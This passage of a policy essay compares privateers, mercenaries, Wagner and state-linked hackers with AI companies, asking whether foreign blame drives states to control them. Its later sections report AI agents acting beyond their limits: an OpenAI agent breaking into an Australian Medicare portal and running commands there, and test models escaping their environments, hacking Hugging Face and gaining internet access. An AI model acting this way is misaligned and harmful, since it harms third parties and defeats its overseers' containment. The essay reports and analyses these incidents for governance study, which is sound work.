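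The moral objection explains even less about the other two practices. Privateers sailed for profit, but under a commission from a legitimate authority. Britain gave up privateering in 1856 but kept paying prize money to its own sailors, which suggests it did not think it wrong to fight for a share of the plunder. Critics of the companies complained more about monopoly, corruption and misrule than about soldiers fighting for wages, which the Crown's soldiers also did.

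### What would decide between Thomson and Percy

If moral disapproval ended the use of mercenaries, it should have grown before governments gave them up, whereas Thomson's account implies that it grew afterwards, as people got used to wars without them. Neither pattern is clear in the parliamentary debates. The share of hostile references to mercenaries that attacked them on moral grounds fell between 1805 and 1991 in Britain, and between 1861 and 1991 in Italy. Politicians were condemning mercenaries on moral grounds well before Britain stopped hiring them, which counts against Thomson, but there is no sign of a rise in moral condemnation that would explain why governments gave them up.

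Later international law fits Thomson's account better. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, cites Percy's finding that mercenaries were rare from the 1870s to the 1960s. When they reappeared in Africa's wars of decolonisation, people saw them as abnormal, and a strong social norm followed. This is close to Thomson's sequence, although much of the anger was about colonial rule rather than pay.

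A law based on the moral objection to fighting for pay would treat a man who fights for money differently from one who fights for a cause. Britain's act of 1819 applied equally to an idealist who wanted to free South America and a veteran who needed wages, and a royal licence could excuse either. The Geneva Conventions' additional protocol of 1977, by contrast, defines a mercenary partly by his desire for private gain. This suggests that the objection to pay shaped the law only long after the nineteenth-century bans.

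In an article also published in 2007, Percy argues that a strong norm can produce weak law, because states tried to define mercenaries by what they found objectionable about them. This explains the twentieth-century definition reasonably well, since a soldier's motive is hard to prove. But if weak law can be evidence of a strong norm, we can't judge the norm's strength from the law alone.

Better evidence for the moral argument would be a government that needed soldiers and could hire useful foreigners, but refused because it thought hiring them was wrong. The United States decided against recruiting Gurkhas, soldiers from Nepal, during the Vietnam War, but its stated worry was communist propaganda (Thomson, p. 146). The closest nineteenth-century case is Prussia, which stopped recruiting foreigners in 1813, during a war for its independence. But its reformers did so because they expected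 citizens to fight better, which is the nationalist argument rather than the moral one.

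## Why some states still use private force they can deny

If states gave up private force because other states held them responsible for it, they should use it again where they can avoid responsibility. If they gave it up because their own forces were better value, they should use it again where private forces are cheaper or more capable. The two conditions often occur together, because fighters whom no government openly employs are easy to disown and may also be cheap. The cases that best separate the two explanations are those in which a government had to choose between deniability and cheaper or more capable forces.

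### When a private act counts as a state's

Attribution is the legal judgement that a private person's act counts as the act of a state. The main rules are in a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but according to the Hoover Institution, lawyers understand many of them to reflect customary international law. An act counts as the state's if:

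- an organ of the state, such as its army or police, committed it, even if the officers exceeded their orders;
- the law had given a private person or company some governmental authority, and they were using it at the time, as when a security firm guards prisoners;
- the person acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control;
- the state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

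The rule on delegated authority would probably cover a privateer, because his letter of marque gave him a legal power to capture ships. The Hoover Institution notes that a state cannot escape responsibility by outsourcing governmental functions. A government that wants to escape it has a better chance if it gives its fighters no legal powers, because its responsibility then depends on how closely it controlled them.

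The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had paid, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The court decided that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The court still found that the United States had broken the law through its own conduct, including arming the rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

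States also have a duty not to let people use their territory to harm other states. A state can break this duty even if none of the harm counts as its own act. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court held Albania responsible without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The duty requires only reasonable care to prevent harm, like the "due diligence" rule in the *Alabama* dispute. Several states can have such duties when a private military company is involved. *States' International Obligations to Control Private Military & Security Companies* (Tonkin, 2009) examines the obligations of the state that hires a company, the state where the company is based and the state where it operates.

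Thomson concluded that states came to accept responsibility for any violence from their territory. Modern law requires less of them, and it also gives them a reason not to supervise the people they support. A government that plans those people's operations makes incidents less likely, but is easier to blame for the ones that happen. In the earlier invented example, licensing brought a gain of 30 with loose supervision and little blame, but only 10 with close supervision and more blame. If closer supervision is what raises the chance of blame, the government does better to supervise loosely, even though incidents are then three times as likely.

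### Russia and the Wagner Group

The Wagner Group was a Russian private army led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman who had grown rich on state catering contracts. It fought in Ukraine and Syria in the 2010s. Russian private forces have also taken part in several African conflicts since 2017, as Bamigboye and Kinsey (2026) describe in *Beyond the 'mercenary' label*.

For years Russia denied that Wagner acted for it. In January 2020 President Vladimir Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya did not represent the Russian state or receive money from it. Russian law did not provide for private military companies, so Wagner formally had no governmental authority.

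Denial sometimes reduced the danger of war. In February 2018 a force that included Wagner fighters attacked a base in eastern Syria where American troops were working with local allies. The American defence secretary, James Mattis, later told the Senate that Russian commanders had assured the Americans that the attackers were not theirs, and that he had then ordered the force destroyed. American aircraft killed many of the attackers. Russia could treat the deaths as a private matter, but would have found an acknowledged attack on Russian troops much harder to ignore. The risk of entanglement had given early American leaders a reason to restrain their citizens, but Russia avoided entanglement in this case by abandoning its fighters.

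Wagner often had little need for a legal defence in Africa. Bamigboye and Kinsey note that many of its alleged victims are citizens of the states that invited it in, which makes prosecution there unlikely. They also find that the law of state responsibility is rarely used against such forces, because using it depends on political will. The government of a country such as Mali, which had asked for the fighters, was unlikely to bring a claim against Russia.

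Cost may have mattered too. Lawyers for citizens of the Central African Republic told the International Criminal Court in October 2025 that Wagner had helped keep the country's leadership in power in exchange for control of mining sites. If so, Russia gained influence there while others paid much of the cost, much as privateers had lived on their prizes. Wagner's early history therefore fits both explanations, since the force was deniable and partly paid for itself.

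Prigozhin stopped denying his link to Wagner in September 2022, when he said he had founded it in 2014. By then he was recruiting convicts for the war in Ukraine, and in the following months he publicly accused the defence minister and the head of the general staff of withholding ammunition from his men. On June 10, 2023, the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by July 1, and Prigozhin refused. On June 23 and 24 his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove towards Moscow, before he called them back under a deal brokered by the president of Belarus.

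Three days later Putin said that the state had fully funded Wagner, paying it more than 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) in the year to May 2023. This contradicted years of denials. Under the *Nicaragua* test, however, funding alone would not make Russia legally responsible for Wagner's acts. The court has also accepted that a state is responsible for a group that depends on it completely. Full funding would support the argument that Wagner was that dependent on Russia, but the mutiny weakens it, since a completely dependent force could hardly have marched on the capital.

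Prigozhin died in a plane crash that August. The defence ministry took over much of Wagner's work in Africa through a new force, the Africa Corps, which replaced Wagner in Mali in 2025.

Danger at home explains this takeover much better than responsibility to other states. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Wagner in 2021, and the United States had designated it a transnational criminal organisation in January 2023, but Russia kept using it. A government that feared foreign blame would have distanced itself from the fighters or sent them home. Russia instead gave up deniability to gain control of them. It put them under its defence ministry, which made it more responsible for what they did, because a state is responsible for the acts of its own forces even when they disobey orders.

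The takeover began before the mutiny, however, with the order to sign contracts. The ministry may have wanted a single command in Ukraine, or simply to defeat a rival. The mutiny then turned a quarrel over command into an obvious threat to the government. By 2023, journalists and foreign governments had also exposed so much about Wagner that Russia had little deniability left to lose. Foreign pressure may therefore have made the takeover easier without being the reason for it.

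Distance probably matters here, as it did for the English East India Company's army. In Africa, Wagner worked far from Moscow, but the war in Ukraine brought tens of thousands of its men to Russia's border.

A state gains one legal advantage by absorbing private fighters into its own forces, because the usual treaty definition of a mercenary excludes members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict. Bamigboye and Kinsey give the example of Papua New Guinea, whose 1997 contract with the company Sandline enrolled the company's men as special constables, which helped them avoid being labelled mercenaries. But making a fighter an official also makes the state answerable for him, so a government can't easily escape both the law on mercenaries and the law on state responsibility.

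### Hackers and privateers

Private hackers are even easier for a state to deny, because the victim may not know who attacked it. Technical experts call identifying the attacker "attribution" too, but this is a separate problem from attributing the attack to a state under the law. Investigators might prove that a particular man broke into a network without being able to show that his government directed him.

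In *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022), the political scientist Florian Egloff compares hackers with the armed ships of the early modern period. Military and intelligence hackers correspond to navies, and ordinary cybercriminals to pirates. He places "semi-state actors" between the two because, like privateers and chartered companies, they are neither fully public nor independent of a state. He emphasises that these relationships change, since the same people can work for themselves at one time and for a government at another.

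The theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts in 2014 shows how such a relationship can work. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service and two criminal hackers over the breach. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States. According to the indictment, the officers used him to break into Yahoo instead of arresting him. The officers allegedly got access to the email accounts of journalists and officials, and Belan searched the same accounts for gift cards and credit card numbers.

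Belan's alleged profit resembles prize money, but he held no commission, and no court supervised what he took. He was closer to Sir Walter Raleigh, who raided on a hint of approval. This arrangement is more useful than a commission to a government that wants deniability, but it is riskier for the hacker, who can expect none of the legal protection a captured privateersman had.

The comparison also suggests why this kind of private force is hard to end. Closing ports to privateers helped stop them, but a hacker can work from home, so other countries can do little to him as long as his own government refuses to extradite him.

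### American letters of marque for hackers

Several American politicians want to license private hackers openly. Representative David Schweikert introduced the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* that August, and Senator Mike Lee followed in July 2026 with the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*. Both bills rely on Congress's constitutional power to grant letters of marque. Lee said in a press release, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), that hackers would raid America's enemies while "splitting the profits with the federal government".

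Neither bill has made much progress. In early September 2026 PolicySoup's page on the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* showed Schweikert's bill still before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and PolicyRisk's page on the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* listed no cosponsors or votes for Lee's. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

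On August 12, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), a memorandum creating a programme in which vetted companies hack foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. As Hardy (2026) points out in *Missed the Marque*, the memorandum relies on law enforcement powers and never mentions letters of marque.

The table compares these plans with the American privateering rules of 1812.

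| | Rules of 1812 | Schweikert bill | Lee bill | White House memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Enemy ships | People or foreign governments the president links to cybercrime | Foreign people and groups on a public list | Foreign criminal groups not wholly run by a government |
| Permission | A commission | A letter of marque | A letter of marque | Written approval for each operation |
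| Bond | $5,000 or $10,000 | Set by the president | Set by the president | At least $1 million, if the government requires one |
| Oversight | A prize court ruled on every capture | None specified | The holder keeps a log for five years | Reports to the programme and a yearly review of each company |
| Liability | Owners could have to pay damages | Not addressed | No lawsuits over expressly authorized acts | Not addressed |

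Both bills provide for less oversight than the law of 1812 did. Under Lee's bill, a holder could seize cryptocurrency without a court deciding whose it was. The holder would have to log the seizure but not report it to Congress or a judge. The president could claim up to 15 percent of what each holder recovered, to pay for bounties. Leftover government funds would go to a general fund for crime victims. The bill's stated aims include returning stolen money, but it sets out no procedure for the people who lost it to claim it. Schweikert's bill would allow private people to seize suspects abroad as well as their property.

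The memorandum is much stricter. Officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must review every operation. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its permission, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

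### Why license hackers at all?

Supporters mostly argue that the government lacks the capacity to fight cybercrime alone. Schweikert said that its current tools "are failing to keep pace" (Schweikert's office, 2025, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act*). Hardy cites Tom Uren's argument in *Lawfare* that the FBI can pursue only the most important criminal groups, while the military and intelligence agencies have other priorities. Private companies could fill the gap. The National (2026) reports a comparison with "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay outsiders for finding flaws in their software.

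The same argument is now being applied to the armed forces. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a trial in which contractors would break into foreign networks for the military's Cyber Command but leave any attack to the government (Breaking Defense, *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations*, 2026). Getting into a network can take months or years, and some experts told Breaking Defense that China has ten times as many cyber personnel as the United States.

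Critics worry about reprisals, lawsuits and precedent. Gary Brown, a former legal counsel for Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that contractors who worked from their own computers could become legitimate military targets. He also feared that the plan would weaken the protection that the United States has promoted for civilian infrastructure. Lee's protection from lawsuits would not bind British courts, and WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns companies about liability abroad, noting that the UK Supreme Court has denied a foreign state immunity over the hacking of people in Britain.

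Even the protection American law offers is uncertain. The anti-hacking statute exempts law enforcement, but no court has decided whether the exemption covers a private company working for the government, according to *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hardy thinks good companies will stay away because the memorandum carries a lot of risk and no obvious reward for them. In mid-October the government was still appointing people to run the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

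Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy has raised the older objection, liability, to proposals to revive letters of marque at sea. Recalling the *Alabama* award, he doubts that American taxpayers want to be liable for what a few adventurers do.

That objection applies to hackers too, because none of these plans offers much deniability. A letter of marque would give its holder government authority, and the memorandum puts every operation under federal direction. The security blog PostQuantum argues that federal direction answers the charge of vigilantism but also makes the operations acts of the United States. Thomson thought modern leaders had to hide their part in private violence, but the American government announced the programme.

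This supports the cost explanation, since the United States is accepting responsibility to get skills it lacks. Accountability may still have influenced the programme's design, because the ban on operations that would count as a use of force rules out those that would give another state the strongest grounds to retaliate. But accountability need not explain why the bills proposing loose supervision stalled while the strict memorandum went ahead, since most bills stall and a president can sign a memorandum without a vote in Congress.

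The choice of targets also means that blame is unlikely to do the sponsor much harm. Few governments will openly defend a gang of online thieves, and few African governments that had hired Wagner would complain about it. In both cases, private force returned where the people it harmed had no state likely to defend them. That matters at least as much as whether the sponsor could deny its role.

Some criminal hackers do have state backing, though. Hardy criticises the memorandum for excluding the state-linked hackers who do the most damage, but it excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, point out that the memorandum presumes a group has no such connection unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A company could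 therefore receive permission to attack hackers whom a foreign intelligence service protects and sometimes employs. The law firm Steptoe warns that such operations could lead hostile states to step up the attacks they carry out with criminals. The United States would then be in conflict with another government over a private company's operation that US officials had approved in writing.

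## Being held responsible for AI companies as a motive to take control

Companies in the White House hacking programme will need written government approval for each operation. AI companies don't need approval to run their systems, but those systems can also do damage abroad. In June 2026, an AI system got into an Australian government website. If Thomson's account of private violence also applies to AI, foreign complaints about such incidents could push governments to take control of AI capabilities. So far, Australia seems to have blamed the company, not the United States.

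### What taking control would mean

A state takes control of AI capabilities when it assumes ownership of AI systems or the authority to decide how they are developed, allocated or used. Thomson's three questions about armed forces help distinguish the policies this could involve.

| Arrangement | Who decides on development and release | Who gets to use the system | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
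| Disclosure rules | The company | Whoever pays | The company |
| Official approval before release | The company, but the state can refuse | Whoever pays, once the state approves | The company |
| State allocation | The company, the state or both | Users the state chooses | The company |
| Nationalised developer | The state | Users the state chooses | The state |

American law falls mostly in the first row of the table. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. A government can also stop partway down the table. After 1784 the English East India Company was roughly in the second row, since a government board could overrule its decisions but the company kept its army.

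Ownership is harder to define for an AI developer than for a ship. Thomson counts a force's men as well as its weapons and money. The equivalent for AI would include a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the chips it runs on and the researchers who know how to improve it. A state could seize the weights and chips, but the researchers could resign.

A government that mainly feared foreign blame would want the power to stop dangerous systems. It would have much less reason to own the developers, because a state-owned developer's mistakes would be harder to disown. Russia, for example, became more answerable for Wagner's fighters when it put them under its defence ministry. So the accountability motive fits the second row of the table better than the fourth.

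### How AI companies differ from privateers

Unlike a privateer, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had no government commission for what its system did in Australia. It is closer to the British shipyard that built the *Alabama*, a private business whose product did damage abroad. This comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because the shipyard was supplying one side in a war.

AI models are also general-purpose, so a state that banned every model capable of hacking would probably lose models that write software and do research. A state that gave up privateering lost only its privateers. V in the earlier inequality would therefore be enormous, and a government would tolerate a lot of foreign blame before giving up that much. It would more likely choose closer supervision.

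AI models also differ from privateers in that they can be copied. A government could stop issuing commissions to privateers, and neutral countries could close their ports to the ships already at sea. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen. Britain could wait for neutrals to complain and then tighten the rules on its privateers, but a government worried about copies would have to act before release.

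An AI company may ignore the government's orders, as George II had to worry that a privateer's captain would. But a company that obeys every order may still not control its own system, or even know what the system has done.

A ship had to leave from some country's port, so it was fairly easy to tell whose territory an attack had come from. An AI system may run on a server in one country, belong to a company in another and do its damage in a third. The rule that states answer for violence from their territory doesn't make clear whether the country with the server or the country with the company is responsible.

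Accountability would lead a government to take control of an AI company only if the company's system caused harm abroad and another state blamed the home government for it. The home government would also have to find that disowning the company didn't work and that closer supervision looked inadequate.

### The Australian Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public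 health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

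Slow news had also protected the East India Company from supervision. An AI company that runs billions of tests can take weeks to find out what one of its own agents did, although distance no longer causes the delay.

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

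Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, describes archived code that directed visitors to an address on the site that required no login. If so, the agent may have gone where the site sent it. But according to OpenAI's email, the model had also found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had used it to read program files and create a small test file. An open address could explain how the agent reached the server, but it is a weaker explanation for what the agent did there. Services Australia later confirmed that the vulnerability was real.

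According to White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, this was the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent accessing a government website without human instruction. *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026) describes another OpenAI escape that summer. In July the company said that models it was testing had got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Because Hugging Face is also American, the incident gave foreign governments less reason to complain.

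Later models could do much more harm. In December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both of these OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the products the public can use. But the agent in Australia also lacked the usual safeguards, so the tests may be a fairly good guide to internal agents like that one.

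### Whom Australia blamed

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in New York on September 23. He called OpenAI's delay in reporting it unacceptable and raised the matter in person with its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026). Combs's *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI would face legal consequences. Australia's response included a task force, a parliamentary inquiry and a possible referral to the federal police. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) presents the case of outside experts who wanted prosecutors to go further.

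All of this was aimed at the company. No state appears to have held another government responsible for what a private company's AI system did abroad. Australia seems to have made no public demand on Washington like the ones the British minister made about French privateers in 1793. It may have protested privately, since governments often keep diplomatic complaints secret.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on the same day, and Altman spoke. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua report, summarises what several governments said. France urged states to write common rules through the UN, and Britain said governments must make sure AI companies are transparent. The American representative said rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. The report mentions no state blaming Washington for OpenAI's agents, and Xinhua, a Chinese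 state news agency, would probably have reported it if one had.

Several things could explain why Australia pursued the company. The harm was small, and the US government had not authorised the agent. Australia is also an American ally, and complaints have historically worked best for rulers who had some leverage over the other side, as Frederick the Great did.

OpenAI may also have been easier to reach than its home government. A company that wants to keep doing business in a country has a reason to answer its prime minister and obey its courts. The Mughal emperor also put pressure on the East India Company because he could reach it. If this is the main reason, home governments should expect more blame when a company has nothing to lose in the injured country or can't pay for all the damage.

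The East India Company turned to London for help in the Mughal case, which suggests another way a home government could become involved. An AI company facing a ruinous foreign penalty might ask its own government to oppose the penalty. The government would then enter the dispute by defending the company, even if nobody had blamed it at first.

Australia's government now has more reason to pass an AI safety law, which it hopes to do in 2027. Such a law could reduce the need for an AI company's home government to control it, much as other countries restricted privateers by closing their ports to them, even while the privateers' own governments still licensed them. But a country can keep an AI company out of its market more easily than it can keep the company's agents out of its networks.

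### Washington's complaint about Chinese companies

The United States came closer to blaming another government in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies said the six companies had collected billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and used intermediaries to get around American companies' regional restrictions.

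This dispute is about what people at AI companies did, not about an AI system acting without instructions, but it still shows how a government responds when another state complains about its AI companies.

The agencies wrote that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of directing them. Awareness alone would not be enough to attribute the companies' acts to China under international law, but it could matter to a state's separate duty to prevent harm from its territory, as it did in the case of the mines in Albanian waters.

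The comparison is weak because a minefield is plainly dangerous to other states, while distillation is common and not itself illegal. Distillation can break a company's terms of use, and some of it might be intellectual-property theft, but a government does not obviously have a duty to stop every breach of a foreign company's terms.

American officials complained to China directly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes talks in Chengdu in July at which the Americans warned Chinese regulators that some of this activity could be theft. According to a US official, the Chinese replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

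China's public response in September was less accommodating. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. The ministry had already said in July that American companies distilled Chinese models too, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

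In Thomson's argument, governments take control after they try and fail to disown the people responsible. China instead defended what these companies were doing, much as Britain defended its captures of Dutch ships in the Seven Years' War. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation, though they do not tell companies to distil American models. A government that wants the activity to continue has little reason to take control to stop it.

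That could change if foreign pressure did enough damage. On November 16 the United States said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Such restrictions hurt Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models. But the United States was already restricting chips for strategic reasons, so the announcement isn't good evidence that it was punishing China for its companies' conduct. The agencies addressed their own recommendations to American companies, advising them to detect suspicious users, subtly alter the answers those users receive and share intelligence.

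### A company that could not contain its own models

OpenAI's failures are the best evidence that closer supervision is needed. The company improved its test security after the Hugging Face attack, but in September its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, and it paused training for the second time (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause to September 20 through October 1 and says that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it also says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

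These failures show that a leading company could not reliably contain its own systems, but they are not evidence that government supervision has failed, because the United States had barely tried it. Stricter rules worked fairly well on British privateers in the Seven Years' War. The case for going straight to government ownership is therefore weak when a government has not yet tried strict rules.

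American politicians who want more control over AI companies also have domestic reasons. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, warns about developers losing control of their agents and wants independent monitors inside the companies. The senator cites threats to public safety, the economy and national security, which would justify supervision even if no foreign government complained.

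### Would approval make a government more answerable?

Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It had not become law by December 4. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models.

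Approving a company's model could make it harder for a government to disown the company. Hudson Gurney objected to royal licences for service in foreign armies for this reason, and Thomson's point about states that claim a monopoly of force (p. 149) leads to the same conclusion. If American officials had approved the model that broke into a foreign network, the injured government could say that the officials had read the test results and let the company go ahead.

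Approving an AI model would differ from issuing a letter of marque, which authorised the act that foreigners complained about. Officials who approve a model would be allowing its sale, not its use for hacking. Governments also approve medicines and aircraft, and people harmed by them usually seek compensation from the manufacturer. Under the law of attribution, approval alone would probably not make a company's acts count as the state's, but the state would still be responsible for its own conduct, including a careless review.

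Approval might reduce a government's liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Two cases suggest that a government is less likely to be held liable if it supervises properly than if it does nothing. Washington's government accepted liability in 1793 only for the weeks before it enforced its rules, and Britain paid for the damage done by the *Alabama* because it had not shown due diligence.

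The earlier example, which uses invented numbers, shows why the quality of the review matters. In it, q is the chance of a serious incident, r is the chance of being blamed for it, and the loss from being blamed is 1,000.

| Policy | q | r | Expected cost of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0.3 | 0.2 | 60 |
| Careful review, but other states blame the government for approving | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 |
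| Careful review, which other states accept as due care | 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Superficial review, and other states blame the government for approving | 0.25 | 0.5 | 125 |

If approval raises r from 0.2 to 0.5, the review has to bring q below 0.12 to reduce the expected blame. A careful review may do so, but a superficial one makes officials aware of the danger without doing much to prevent it, which is probably the worst position for a government that fears blame. This calculation excludes the cost of the review and the value of useful models that it delays.

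A government also can't avoid responsibility by not investigating what its companies' models can do. Once a public body such as AISI has published evidence that a company's models can break into well-defended networks, the company's home government will struggle to claim that it could not have known.

Requiring approval before a model's release would not have covered the agent in Australia, because OpenAI was using it internally. To prevent a similar incident, officials would need authority over how companies train, test and use unreleased models.

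This suggests that control could lead to accountability as well as result from it. A government might start approving models to protect its own citizens. Foreign governments might then blame it for the models it approved, which would give it a reason to demand more authority over the companies, including over their internal systems.

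## Cost, expertise, national control and fear of private power as motives over AI

Foreign blame has so far given Washington little reason to take over AI companies, so a government that wants more control probably has other motives. Some of the motives that help explain the end of private violence may now favor leaving AI to private companies. States stopped relying on privateers partly because they gained more money and better warships of their own. In AI, private companies have more money for the work than governments have set aside, and more people who know how to do it.

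### Who can afford advanced AI?

If cost is the main motive, governments are likely to leave AI development to companies as long as the companies pay for it, much as poor kings left raiding to shipowners. Governments are likely to take over when they can do the work more cheaply themselves or when the companies run out of money.

So far the companies are paying for AI. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, 2026) put capital spending plans for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or as much as $740 billion in all. Public AI budgets are much smaller. South Korea, one of the more ambitious governments, planned to triple its AI budget for 2026 to 10.1 trillion won, or about $7 billion, which the four companies would spend in less than four days at that rate. The US Defense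 Department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, much of it for drones.

These budgets reflect what governments have chosen to spend rather than the most they could spend. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so matching the four companies' spending would take roughly a tenth of its budget. It would take more than South Korea's entire national budget. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because much of the companies' money pays for data centres that serve customers. A state that wanted one advanced model for its own use would need far fewer data centres.

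Buying the developers would be expensive too. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. The authority to block a dangerous model costs little more than the salaries of the officials who use it. Cost is therefore a reason to regulate AI companies rather than own them.

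A government might still want a share of the profits. In June 2026 President Trump said he was talking to AI executives about the government acquiring "pieces" of their companies (Stein, 2026, *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives About Acquiring ‘Pieces’*). Sam Altman of OpenAI had discussed a plan with him in which companies would voluntarily give up shares and the public would receive dividends. Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible candidates, but Anthropic was staying out of the plan (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*).

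This resembles the yearly payments that Parliament took from the East India Company without settling who owned Bengal. A shareholder can collect dividends without deciding how a company trains or releases its models. Trump also had a political reason, saying that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better".

Parliament's income from the company gave it a reason to supervise the company, but a government that relied on AI dividends might hesitate to block a profitable model.

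The cost explanation would look wrong if a government bought a financially healthy AI developer at full price when a contract would have provided the same service. It would look more plausible if a developer ran short of money and accepted official control in return for a rescue, as the East India Company did in 1773.

### Could a government do the work itself?

A government that lacks expertise should buy from companies or supervise them, and take over only when it has people who can do the work. Britain did roughly this in India, where it supervised the East India Company for decades before taking over its existing administration.

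Public bodies can train large, useful AI models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion weights. It was well behind the leading companies' models at release, so it doesn't show that a public body can build one of the most capable models.

A state could acquire expertise by taking over an AI company if the researchers stayed. If AI systems come to do most AI research, whoever holds the model weights and the chips will need fewer researchers, so a government could take over a company with less fear that its researchers would resign.

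For now, governments' expertise in AI is mainly in testing. The UK's AI Security Institute can test how well a model can hack and warn a minister if it is dangerous, but that doesn't mean the institute could build such a model or make it safe.

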